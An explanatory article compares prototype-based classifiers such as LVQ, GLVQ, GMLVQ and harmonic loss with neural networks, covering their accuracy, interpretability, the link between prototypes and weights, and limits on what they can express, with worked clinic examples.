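# Prototype-Based Classifiers as an Interpretable Alternative to Neural Networks: Accuracy, Expressiveness and Explanations

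## What is a prototype-based classifier, and why is it called interpretable?

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts new cases into categories by comparing them with a small set of typical cases, called prototypes. The best-known family of such models is learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen of the Helsinki University of Technology developed. Supporters offer prototype models as an alternative to neural networks. A network may be more accurate, but a prototype model is called interpretable because its decisions can be explained by showing that the new case resembled one prototype more than another. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much less accurate it is and how much the resemblance explains.

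### Classification, neural networks and regularisation

Classification means assigning cases to categories, or classes, such as labelling a tissue sample benign or malignant. The model receives each case as a list of numbers, called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model using cases whose class people already know. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy on the training cases means little, because a model can memorise them. Researchers therefore measure test accuracy on cases they kept out of training.

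A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a non-linear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to reduce the network's errors. Few individual weights have a meaning that a person could put into words, which is why people call such models black boxes.

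A model with that many weights can also overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its training data and then does badly on new cases. Regularisation techniques reduce overfitting during training. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and early stopping ends the training once accuracy on held-back data no longer improves. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) took a plain nine-layer network and searched for the best mixture of 13 regularisation techniques for each of 40 tabular datasets. The plain network then outperformed specialised neural architectures and XGBoost, a strong method that adds up many decision trees. A prototype model that beats a carelessly trained network may therefore still be less accurate than a well-regularised one.

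Prototype models overfit too. In the manual for their *LVQ_PAK* software, Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992) warned of "overlearning", in which accuracy on test data rises to an optimum and then slowly declines as the prototypes become too closely tuned to the training cases. They recommended stopping early, after roughly 50 to 200 training steps per prototype.

### The nearest-prototype rule

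A prototype has the same features as the cases, plus a class label. The nearest-prototype rule gives a new case the label of the closest prototype.

Suppose that a clinic measures two blood markers, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model has one prototype for healthy people, at A = 3 and B = 2, and one for ill people, at A = 6 and B = 3. A new patient has A = 3 and B = 3. The usual (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the summed squared differences:

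- to the healthy prototype, √(0² + 1²) = 1
- to the ill prototype, √(3² + 0²) = 3

The healthy prototype is nearer, so the model classifies the patient as healthy. The border between the classes consists of the points equally far from both prototypes, which here form the line 3A + B = 16. With several prototypes per class, the border is made up of several straight pieces.

An older method, nearest-neighbour classification, stores every training case and compares the new case with all of them. Biehl, Hammer and Villmann (2017), in *Prototype-based Models for the Supervised Learning of Classification Schemes*, point out that because each stored case counts equally, a single mislabelled one can distort the border between classes. A few well-placed prototypes give a smoother border, which should be more accurate on new data, so using few prototypes is a kind of regularisation.

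### How training places the prototypes

Kohonen's original procedure, LVQ1, repeatedly picks a training case at random and finds the closest prototype. That prototype moves towards the case if their labels match and away from it if they differ, while all other prototypes stay where they are. The size of the move is a fixed fraction of the gap between the two, called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, a healthy patient at (3, 3) moves the healthy prototype from B = 2 to B = 2.05. If the patient were ill, the prototype would move to B = 1.95 instead.

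This works well in practice, but it is a heuristic. Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden (2017) explain in *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?* that the original LVQ methods do not minimise any well-defined loss function. In one later version, LVQ2.1, the prototypes could drift apart without limit over a long training run. Whenever a case falls close to the border between the nearest prototype of the right class and the nearest of a wrong class, LVQ2.1 moves the first towards the case and the second away from it. In the mid-1990s, Sato and Yamada showed in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* that the drift arises because each move is proportional to the prototype's own distance from the case. If a correctly classified case is at distance 2 from the right prototype and 3 from the wrong one, the wrong prototype retreats by three parts while the right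 one approaches by only two, so repulsion outweighs attraction.

Their replacement, generalized LVQ (GLVQ), starts from a score for each training case:

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. The score lies between −1 and +1, and a negative value means a correct classification. For the patient above, if healthy, d⁺ = 1 and d⁻ = 3, so μ = −2/4 = −0.5. If the patient was ill after all, the distances change places and μ is +0.5, an error. (Implementations mostly use squared distances. These are 1 and 9 here and give −0.8, with the same sign.)

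The GLVQ cost is the sum of f(μ) over all training cases, where f is an increasing function, and training moves the prototypes in the direction that lowers this sum fastest. An S-shaped f gives the most weight to cases near the border, because a small prototype move can still change how they are classified. The formula also reverses the balance between attraction and repulsion. In the example with distances 2 and 3, attraction is now stronger by three to two, and the prototypes settle.

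Sato and Yamada tested this on printed Chinese characters, 500 classes in 13 fonts, with one prototype per class. The error rate on the test half of the data was 0.05%, or about three characters in 6,500, compared with 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% for using each class's average as its prototype. Clean print is an easy problem by later standards. The score μ was also useful after training. When the system declined to classify any character with μ of −0.02 or higher, it rejected 0.08% of the characters and made no errors on the rest.

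### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

In *The Coming of Age of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Models*, Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2021) call a model interpretable if people can follow how it works, and explainable if it is chosen for its accuracy and explained later with additional tools. They count prototype methods as interpretable, along with linear regression and decision trees.

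The best-known argument for building interpretable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). An explanation added to a black box afterwards is typically a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the black box would be unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misleads in one case out of ten.

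Two models can also agree on their outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

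Rudin also uses COMPAS as an example of an unnecessary black box. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

This goes against a common belief, stated in the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), that accuracy and explainability tend to move in opposite directions and that simple models do only modestly on complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. Part of the evidence is a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped people find faults in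 the data, and correcting those brought significant gains. Rudin also argues from theory that finite data often allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set, and that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to think a good interpretable model exists, but it does not help anyone find that model or guarantee that it will use prototypes.

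In tests on tabular data, interpretable models lose little or no accuracy compared with opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models won by a limited margin, and another in public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The same paper also supports keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, because predictors built from those explanations alone performed almost as well as the black box. Interpretable models may also have disadvantages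 other than lower accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables, found that models optimised for sparsity took significantly longer to train. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) grant that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text. They propose making the networks themselves interpretable, for example by building prototypes into them.

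*No silver bullet* raises a separate objection to the word "interpretable", arguing that people often cannot find a correct and concise reason for a prediction by inspecting such a model. A path through a decision tree, for instance, may test several features that had no bearing on the outcome, and the reader has to compute which ones mattered. The article proposes calculating rigorous explanations for interpretable models too, which is fast for decision trees.

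### Why prototype models count as interpretable

For shallow prototype models, which compare cases directly in the input space, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, rest the claim on three conditions:

1. The prototypes lie in the input space, or map easily back to it, so that each one looks like a case.
2. People can understand the formula for the distance, and hence how a case differs from a prototype.
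3. The decision rule is simple, such as "the nearest prototype wins".

The clinic's model meets all three. A doctor can read "A = 3, B = 2" as a patient, check both distances by hand and see why the smaller distance determines the prediction.

The first condition is weaker than it looks. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) notes that LVQ can put a prototype anywhere among the possible feature values, so the "typical patient" may be nobody who ever came to the clinic. The prototype may not even be typical. Villmann and colleagues stress that GLVQ does not guarantee prototypes that represent their class, since two prototypes can move away from the border by equal amounts without changing the accuracy. In the example, prototypes at (0, 1) and (9, 4) produce the same border as those at (3, 2) and (6, 3), and so the same decision for every patient, yet a doctor might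 never have met anyone like them. Adding a term to the cost function that penalises the distance between cases and their nearest prototypes keeps the prototypes among the data, and this term should be included if users will be shown the prototypes as typical cases.

The second condition depends on the features. The sum is easy to follow with two blood markers, but few people would check the same formula with the 256 features of the Chinese characters. Many LVQ models also learn a relevance matrix, which sets how much each feature and pair of features counts in the distance, so the reader has to understand these weights too.

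Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that these simple models are less accurate than deep networks because they rely on plain distances and plain rules. They can also be large. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, an LVQ model with one prototype per class needs 150 million numbers because each prototype is a whole image, while the standard network ResNet50 needs 26 million. Deep prototype networks, which make the comparison inside a neural network's internal space, are meant to address both problems.

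### Two kinds of explanation for one prediction

A prototype explanation shows the stored cases, or parts of cases, that the model matched to the input. For the patient at (3, 3), the explanation is that the patient is at distance 1 from the typical healthy person (A = 3, B = 2) and distance 3 from the typical ill person (A = 6, B = 3), and is therefore classified as healthy.

A weight-based explanation gives each feature a number, which is either a weight in the model itself or an estimate made afterwards by an attribution method such as LIME or SHAP. For example, a linear model that computes 3A + B and predicts illness above 16 has the same border as before. Its explanation for the same patient is that marker A contributed 9 and marker B contributed 3, for a total of 12, which is 4 below the threshold. A doctor can see at once that marker A counts three times as much as marker B per unit.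 Unlike the prototypes, though, the weights don't show what healthy and ill patients look like.

Rudin and colleagues use estate agents to illustrate the appeal of explaining by comparison. One agent says only that the price of a house comes from its roof and backyard. This is like a saliency map, which highlights the influential parts of an image. A better agent shows comparable houses and explains how their roofs and backyards led to the price. The analogy is fair to saliency maps, which show where the evidence is but not how the model used it. It is less fair to the linear model above, which is like an agent who works from a price list with a set amount for each square metre of roof and garden. That agent could explain the whole calculation without showing any other houses.

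## How does a prototype differ from a set of weights?

With only one prototype per class, a prototype differs little from a set of weights. The nearest-prototype rule is then a linear classifier whose weights are the coordinates of the prototypes. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score.

### From distances to weights

Write x for the new case and w_k for the prototype of class k. The dot product w_k·x multiplies matching features and adds up the results, and |w_k| is the prototype's distance from the origin. The squared distance between case and prototype expands to

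|x − w_k|² = |x|² − 2 w_k·x + |w_k|²

The term |x|² is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which distance is smallest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

score of class k = w_k·x − |w_k|²/2

The clinic's prototypes are (3, 2) for healthy and (6, 3) for ill, so their scores are 3A + 2B − 6.5 and 6A + 3B − 22.5. Subtracting the healthy score from the ill score gives 3A + B − 16, which is the linear model from the previous section. The patient at (3, 3) scores 8.5 for healthy and 4.5 for ill. The gap of 4 is half the difference between the patient's squared distances to the two prototypes, which are 1 for healthy and 9 for ill. The patient also fell below the linear model's threshold by 4, because the doctor's two explanations described the same calculation.

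An ordinary linear classifier can freely choose the bias, a constant added to each class's score. In a prototype model, the bias must be −|w_k|²/2, where w_k is the prototype for class k. With two classes, this doesn't restrict the decisions the model can represent, because a point and its mirror image across any straight border will produce that border. With more classes, it usually doesn't restrict them either, provided the number of classes is at most one more than the number of features. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no decision, and this leaves enough freedom to make the biases fit.

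The restriction matters when there are many classes and few features. Suppose that a single blood marker separates five classes, with borders at 1, 2, 8 and 9. A linear classifier can produce these borders. With one prototype per class, each border must lie midway between two neighbouring prototypes. The second class's prototype lies between 1 and 2, so the third's must lie between 2 and 3. But the fourth class's prototype lies between 8 and 9, so the third's must also lie between 7 and 8. No point does both. (Models with several prototypes per class escape this limit, and the next section covers them.)

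If all prototypes have the same length, the biases are equal and cancel, so dot product and distance rank the classes in the same order. Some deep prototype networks enforce this by using cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by both lengths and so compares only directions. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) list cosine prototypes alongside Euclidean ones in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*, and describe a version that uses a scaled dot product, in which each prototype serves as a weight vector.

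### Many prototypes, one border

Weights are easy to compute from prototypes, but prototypes are hard to recover from weights because different pairs of prototypes can share a border, as in the clinic's example. With two features x₁ and x₂, prototypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) produce the border x₁ = 0, and so do prototypes at (−100, 5) and (100, 5). Subtracting one prototype from the other gives the weights (2, 0) for the first pair and (200, 0) for the second, which point in the same direction. The border thus determines the weights up to scale, but the prototypes can be any two points that mirror each other across it.

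The freedom to move prototypes without changing any decision grows with the number of features. Shifting all prototypes by the same vector changes no decision if the vector is perpendicular to the differences between them. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes and images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With one prototype per class, the differences between prototypes span at most nine directions, which leaves at least 775 independent directions in which all ten could move together. Someone could add the same meaningless pattern along these directions to every prototype without changing how any image is classified.

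Accuracy alone therefore does not make prototypes typical, but the GLVQ cost somewhat favours typical ones. Shifting the clinic's prototypes along the border to (2, 5) and (5, 6) leaves every decision the same, but the score μ of the healthy patient at (3, 3) worsens from −0.8 to −0.44 (with squared distances), because both prototypes are now further away. The preference reverses for misclassified patients, so GLVQ only tends to produce typical prototypes. Villmann and colleagues also describe a penalty on the distance between the nearest right and nearest wrong prototype, which makes both less typical by drawing them to the border. A doctor could learn from such prototypes where a class ends, but would be misled by taking them for average patients.

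### The relevance matrix: weights inside a prototype model

The plain distance treats all features alike, which is a poor assumption when only a few of them matter. *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization* (2009) introduced what is now called generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), in which training adjusts the distance along with the prototypes:

d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w)

Written out, this distance is the sum of Λ_ij (x_i − w_i)(x_j − w_j) over all pairs of features i and j. The diagonal entries of the relevance matrix Λ weight single features, and the off-diagonal entries weight pairs of features. To prevent negative distances, training adjusts a second matrix Ω and sets Λ = ΩᵀΩ. The distance then equals |Ωx − Ωw|², the squared Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the data. GMLVQ with one prototype per class is therefore still a linear classifier.

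Suppose the clinic's model learns a relevance of 0.9 for marker A, 0.1 for marker B and 0 for the pair. The patient at (3, 3) is now at distance 0.1 from the healthy prototype and 8.1 from the ill one. Repeating the expansion above with Λ gives the weights Λ(w_ill − w_healthy) = (2.7, 0.1). Per unit, marker A now counts 27 times as much as marker B, up from three times. The doctor can read the prototypes, the relevances or the resulting weights, all of which come from the model itself.

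A feature's relevance is different from its weight, though. Relevance measures how strongly the feature affects the distances, but the feature affects the decision only if it also differs between the prototypes (or is linked through Λ to a feature that does). If both prototypes had the same value of B, marker B would still have a relevance of 0.1, but its weight in the decision would be zero.

An earlier method, GRLVQ, learns only the diagonal of Λ. *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) points out that GRLVQ misses features that matter only in combination. If illness depended on the difference between A and B, for example, a suitable Λ would have 0.5 on the diagonal for each marker and −0.5 off the diagonal for the pair. A patient one unit above a prototype on both markers would be at distance zero from it. A doctor who looked only at the diagonal would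 see that the markers are equally relevant, but not that illness depends on their difference.

GMLVQ rescales Λ after every update so that its diagonal sums to 1, which allows the diagonal entries to be read as shares (*Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations*, 2025). But according to *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces* (2024), the diagonal measures relevance only if all features have the same magnitude. If a laboratory switched to units that made the values of marker B ten times larger, the same model would need a diagonal entry for B a hundred times smaller (before rescaling). Users should therefore standardise the features before they compare relevances.

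The IRMA paper also notes that a few directions usually dominate Λ after training. This makes the matrix easier to summarise, but it also makes the prototypes harder to trust, because a prototype can have any value in a direction with zero weight in Λ without changing any distances. The training updates are proportional to Λ(x − w), so they leave that value where it started. Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, regard the tendency to eliminate too many directions as oversimplification and propose a regularisation technique to counter it.

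### Harmonic loss: turning a network's weights into prototypes

Because prototypes and weights are so closely related, one could also train a neural network so that its weights become prototypes. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the last layer.

The last layer of a classification network normally has one weight vector w_k per class. It computes the dot product of each with x, which here stands for the network's internal representation of the input. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Harmonic loss keeps this final step and changes the ones before it:

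1. The layer computes the distance d_k = |x − w_k| to each class's weight vector.
2. Each class gets a probability proportional to 1/d_kⁿ, where the exponent n is a setting chosen in advance.
3. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, as before.

For the clinic's patient, with distances of 1 and 3, the probability of being healthy is 75% for n = 1, 90% for n = 2 and almost 99% for n = 4.

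With dot products, the probability of the correct class approaches 100% only as its score grows towards infinity, so the weights can keep growing for as long as training lasts. With distances, the probability reaches 100% when the weight vector coincides with the case, so the weights can converge to finite values. Baek and colleagues present a proof that each weight vector ends up as a weighted average of its own class's cases, but the proof treats the influence of other classes as negligible. The derivative shows that cases from other classes push the vector away, more strongly the higher the probability the model wrongly gives them of belonging to its class. Where classes overlap, this will displace the vector from the class centre, much as repulsion displaces an LVQ prototype.

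#### Five points and a missing bias

Baek and colleagues illustrate the advantage of distances with five points, each its own class: (0, 0) in the middle and (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) around it. A harmonic layer learned to classify all five almost perfectly, with weights equal to the points. A cross-entropy layer failed on the middle point, they say, because no straight line separates it from the rest.

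The paper's cross-entropy layer fails because it has no biases. At (0, 0) every dot product is zero whatever the weights are, so each class gets a probability of 20%. By the identity at the start of this section, the layer can solve the problem if it uses the points themselves as weights and adds a bias of −|w|²/2, which is 0 for the middle class and −0.5 for the others. At (0, 0) the middle class then scores 0 and the others score −0.5. At (1, 0) the right-hand class scores highest, with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against 0 for the middle class. The other three points work the same way, and multiplying all weights and biases by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as desired. A linear layer can therefore solve the problem with one extra number per class, so the example is no evidence that distances can represent more than an ordinary linear layer with biases.

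#### Results on digits, puzzles and text

On MNIST, Baek and colleagues trained a network with a single layer, so that its weights could be displayed as images. Accuracy was 92.49% with harmonic loss and 92.50% with cross-entropy. The identity implies that the two should be close, since both models are linear classifiers and ten classes in 784 dimensions leave enough freedom to satisfy the constraint linking weights and biases. The harmonic model's weights resembled average digits and were close to zero at the edges of the image, while the cross-entropy model's weights looked like noise.

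This is the clearest demonstration that a model can have readable prototypes without losing accuracy, but part of the contrast may come from a lack of regularisation. Pixels at the edge are almost always blank, so the cross-entropy loss hardly affects their weights, which stay near their random starting values. Weight decay would shrink these weights towards zero, but it would not turn the rest into pictures of digits, because they encode what distinguishes a digit from the other nine.

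The next experiments used five small puzzles with a known structure. In one, the network had to add two numbers modulo 31, as on a clock with 31 hours. The natural way to represent these numbers is as points on a circle, which fits into two dimensions. In 14 of 20 runs with a simple harmonic network, two dimensions captured 100% of the variation in the network's internal representation of the numbers, compared with 35–63% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy did better by this measure when the task was to tell whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 5. Two dimensions then captured 86–98% of the variation, compared with 64–92% with harmonic loss, although Baek and colleagues judged the harmonic model's groups to be cleaner.

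On the addition puzzle, the cross-entropy network trained without weight decay often memorised its training examples and failed to learn the rule. With strong weight decay it did learn the rule, but long after it had memorised the examples, a delay known as grokking. The harmonic network learned the rule quickly without weight decay, so on this task harmonic loss was a more effective regulariser than weight decay. The circles were less clean when the researchers combined distances with softmax, or dot products with the 1/dⁿ formula, so using distances was not enough on its own to produce the cleanest circles.

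The largest test used GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word or piece of a word, so each word or piece in its vocabulary is a class. Baek and colleagues trained a small version, with 128 million weights, once with each loss. The harmonic model had a slightly lower loss on held-out text, 3.146 against 3.159. Its word representations also formed better parallelograms: the step from "jump" to "jumped" was more similar to the step from "fasten" to "fastened". But Baek and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the harmonic model, so the small difference in loss may not come from using distances at all.

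The ImageNet results raise a similar doubt. ResNet-50 reached 75.08% accuracy with harmonic loss and 74.17% with cross-entropy, but the same paper cites an earlier cross-entropy result of 77.6%, so its baseline was not the best available. These experiments support the claim that harmonic loss causes at most a small loss of accuracy, but they don't establish that it matches a well-regularised network, let alone improves on one.

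*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) replaced the Euclidean distance with a range of others and tested them on five image datasets and three families of language models. Cosine distance was the best all-round choice and often matched or beat cross-entropy, which remained a strong baseline on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the image datasets. On one of the language models, Qwen, no version offered a satisfactory trade-off. The success of cosine distance is awkward for the prototype interpretation because this distance ignores the length of vectors, so the weight vector gives only the direction in which a class lies, not a point at its centre.

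Miller-Golub and colleagues measured interpretability by how few dimensions capture most of the variation in the internal representation, and Baek and colleagues partly did the same. This is a weak proxy because, although a low-dimensional representation is easier to plot, nobody tested whether people understood the models better. In a network with many layers, the class centre is a point in the internal space, so displaying it does not produce a picture of a digit or a bird.

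### When can people read an ordinary network's weights?

Weights are easiest to interpret when they apply directly to the input. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) write in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that displaying the weights makes sense for linear models but is not very informative for most networks. The first layer of AlexNet, an early image network, is an exception. Its 96 small filters make sense as colour images because they act on the photograph's red, green and blue values. Weights in later layers are harder to interpret because non-linear functions come between them and the input. A common one sets every negative sum to zero, so whether a weight has any effect depends on the rest of the input.

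Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed this obstacle by changing the architecture. In a bilinear layer, each unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. The product of two sums is a sum over pairs of inputs, so in a network with one such layer the score of a class can be written as xᵀQx, where the matrix Q has a number for each pair. A standard technique, eigendecomposition, then splits Q into separate patterns:

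score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern that one can display as an image, and each λ sets how strongly a match with that pattern counts. The sum equals the network's score exactly. The formula resembles the GMLVQ distance, except that it does not subtract a prototype and λ can be negative, in which case a match counts against the class.

For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, and some of the negative ones respond to an upward curve where that stroke should be. Other patterns resemble a whole digit. In one test, the network had to learn whether an image was similar to either one particular "1" or its photographic negative. The strongest pattern in the weights was that "1", so reading the weights in effect recovered a prototype. The strongest patterns were also stable between training runs, with a cosine similarity of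 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. A handful of patterns per digit preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

How readable the patterns were depended on the kind of regularisation:

- Without regularisation, the patterns focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting.
- Adding random noise to the training images had the largest effect and produced patterns that looked like digits.
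- Weight decay reduced the number of patterns that mattered but hardly changed what they looked like.
- Dropout made little difference, and the overfitting persisted even when it switched off more than half of the units.

An earlier study, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), credited both weight decay and noise with making features more interpretable. The later results suggest that they help in different ways, since weight decay leaves fewer patterns to inspect and noise makes each one clearer. Knowing that a network is well-regularised is therefore not enough to predict whether its weights will be readable. The networks in these experiments were small, and Pearce and colleagues suspect that dropout may matter more in larger ones.

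They also showed that the patterns reflect what the network does. Using only the weights, they constructed faint overlays that made the network mistake other digits for a 3. They could fool an unregularised network by altering only pixels at the outer edge, where the patterns had revealed the overfitting.

The explanations are exact, but they are not simple. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the network classified it correctly because the negative patterns counted least against 5. Pearce and colleagues concede that such explanations are generally less human-friendly than those of other methods. A nearest-prototype model would show the 5 that the drawing most resembled, which is easier to understand.

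A small language model with bilinear layers needed about 6% more data than one with a popular modern alternative to reach the same loss, but did equally well for the same training time. The weights are harder to read in language models, because the inner layers of a deep network have no output classes to start from. Pearce and colleagues first had to find meaningful directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activity. Those directions depend on the data used to find them, so the explanation no longer comes from the weights alone.

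## What limits the functions that prototype models can represent?

How a prototype model can divide cases into classes depends on how many prototypes it has, how it measures distance, and how it turns distances into a decision. Loosening the restrictions on any of these makes the model more expressive, but usually makes its explanations harder to follow.

### The number of prototypes

Each prototype has a cell, which is the region of inputs closer to it than to any other prototype. With Euclidean distance, the border between any two prototypes is straight, which makes every cell convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two inputs in it. A class that does not form a convex region therefore needs several prototypes, and sometimes a very large number.

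Suppose a clinic records each of d markers as a deviation from the average, so values can be negative. A patient is healthy if the product x₁·x₂·…·x_d is positive and ill if it is negative. With two markers, the patients at (1, 2) and (−2, −1) are both healthy, but the patient halfway between them, at (−0.5, 0.5), is ill, so the two healthy patients can't share a cell.

The same argument works for any number of markers, d. Each of the 2^d combinations of signs has its own region, and changing one sign changes the diagnosis. Suppose a cell overlapped two of these regions. On a line between two points of the cell, one in each region, the signs would change one at a time (if two changed together, moving one end of the line slightly would separate them). After the first change, the line would still be inside the cell but in a region with the other diagnosis. Each cell therefore lies within one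 region, so the model needs at least 2^d prototypes, which is 1,024 for ten markers and more than a million for twenty.

A neural network can represent the same function with 2d hidden threshold units, each of which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough and 0 otherwise.

1. In the first layer, d units each check whether one marker is negative.
2. In the second layer, d units count the results. One outputs 1 if at least one marker is negative, the next if at least two are, and so on.
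3. The output adds up the second layer with alternating signs (+1, −1, +1, …). The total is 1 if the number of negative markers is odd and 0 if it is even.

For ten markers, this network has 20 hidden units and 231 weights and biases. The 1,024 prototypes have 10,240 coordinates.

#### Where the data lie

The number of prototypes needed also depends on where the cases are. Suppose that the markers are yes-or-no tests, so every patient is at a corner of a cube, with coordinates of 0 or 1, and that a patient is ill if the number of positive tests is odd, a rule called parity. Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020), in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions*, prove that parity requires exactly d + 1 prototypes. They place them along the diagonal, at (0, …, 0), (1/d, …, 1/d), …, (1, …, 1). A patient with three positive tests out of ten is closest to the prototype whose coordinates are all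 0.3, so alternating the labels along the diagonal classifies every patient correctly. With ten tests, this takes 11 prototypes instead of the earlier 1,024, because there are no patients between the corners whom the model could misclassify.

However, no real patient can have a result of 0.3 on every test. Hajnal and colleagues show that if each prototype must be a possible patient, the model needs all 1,024 corners as prototypes. Changing one test result changes the diagnosis, so every neighbour of an ill prototype is healthy. To be classified correctly, that neighbour needs a healthy prototype closer than the ill one, which is at distance 1. The only corner that close is the neighbour itself, so it must also be a prototype. The same argument then applies to its own neighbours, and eventually to every corner of the cube. Requiring prototypes to look like real cases, which is part of what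 makes them interpretable, can therefore make a model exponentially larger.

The diagonal also shows how a neural network could help a prototype model. The first layer of the network above turns the signs of the markers into zeros and ones, and 11 prototypes can then solve the original ten-marker problem.

Some functions require a very large number of prototypes even when the prototypes can be placed anywhere. In one example, 80 yes-or-no features are grouped into 40 pairs, and the class depends on whether the number of pairs with two yeses is odd. Hajnal and colleagues prove that this function requires at least 2^(n/2) prototypes for n pairs, which is over a million for 40 pairs. A threshold network needs 80 hidden units, 40 to detect the pairs with two yeses and 40 to count them.

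Letting the k nearest prototypes vote doesn't remove the problem either, unless k is large. DiCicco, Podolskii and Reichman (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Complexity and Boolean Circuits*, describe a function of n features that requires exponentially many prototypes when k is at most n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. With no limit on k, voting can represent some functions with exponentially fewer prototypes than using only the nearest one. They also show that proving strong lower bounds for unlimited k would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

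Converting a prototype model into a network increases its size much less than the reverse conversion does. *On the Information Capacity of Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2023) converts a two-class model with m prototypes into a network of about m² threshold units. The first layer has one unit for each pair of opposing prototypes, which computes which of the two is closer to the input. The second layer has one unit for each positive prototype, which computes whether that prototype is closer than all the negative ones. The output unit then computes whether this holds for any positive prototype. With ten prototypes per class, the network has 111 units. In the other direction, the construction in *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neural Circuits* (2024) uses 3^k prototypes to copy a circuit that computes the parity of k equality tests, or 59,049 prototypes for k = 10.

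These examples are worst cases, since real diagnoses rarely depend on whether a count is odd. But Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux argue in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that the difficulty comes from how often the class changes across the input space, and it can change often even when the rule is simple to state. They also give the standard result for methods that average over nearby examples. With ten features, such methods need on the order of 400,000 examples to match the error they reach with 100 examples and one feature. If the data lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions, however, the number of examples needed depends only on the dimension of that surface. This is why distance-based methods can work on images with hundreds of pixels, where most combinations of pixel values never occur.

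### What unlimited prototypes achieve

With enough prototypes, these limits disappear. A classification method is universally consistent if its error rate approaches the lowest possible one as the training data grow, whatever the distribution of the data. Biehl and colleagues note that voting among the k nearest stored cases can reach this minimum if k is chosen carefully. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (Györfi, 2020) proves that a prototype rule called Proto-NN is universally consistent in every metric space where any method can be. How quickly Proto-NN's error rate falls remained an open question.

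There is a similar result for RBF networks, which add up weighted similarities to a set of centres:

G(x) = w₁·g(|x − c₁|/σ₁) + … + w_m·g(|x − c_m|/σ_m)

Each c is a centre, each w a weight and each σ a width that sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A common choice for g is the Gaussian, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 as distance grows. Park and Sandberg showed in 1993 that such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation (recounted in Ismayilova and Ismayilov, 2023, *On the universal approximation property of radial basis function neural networks*).

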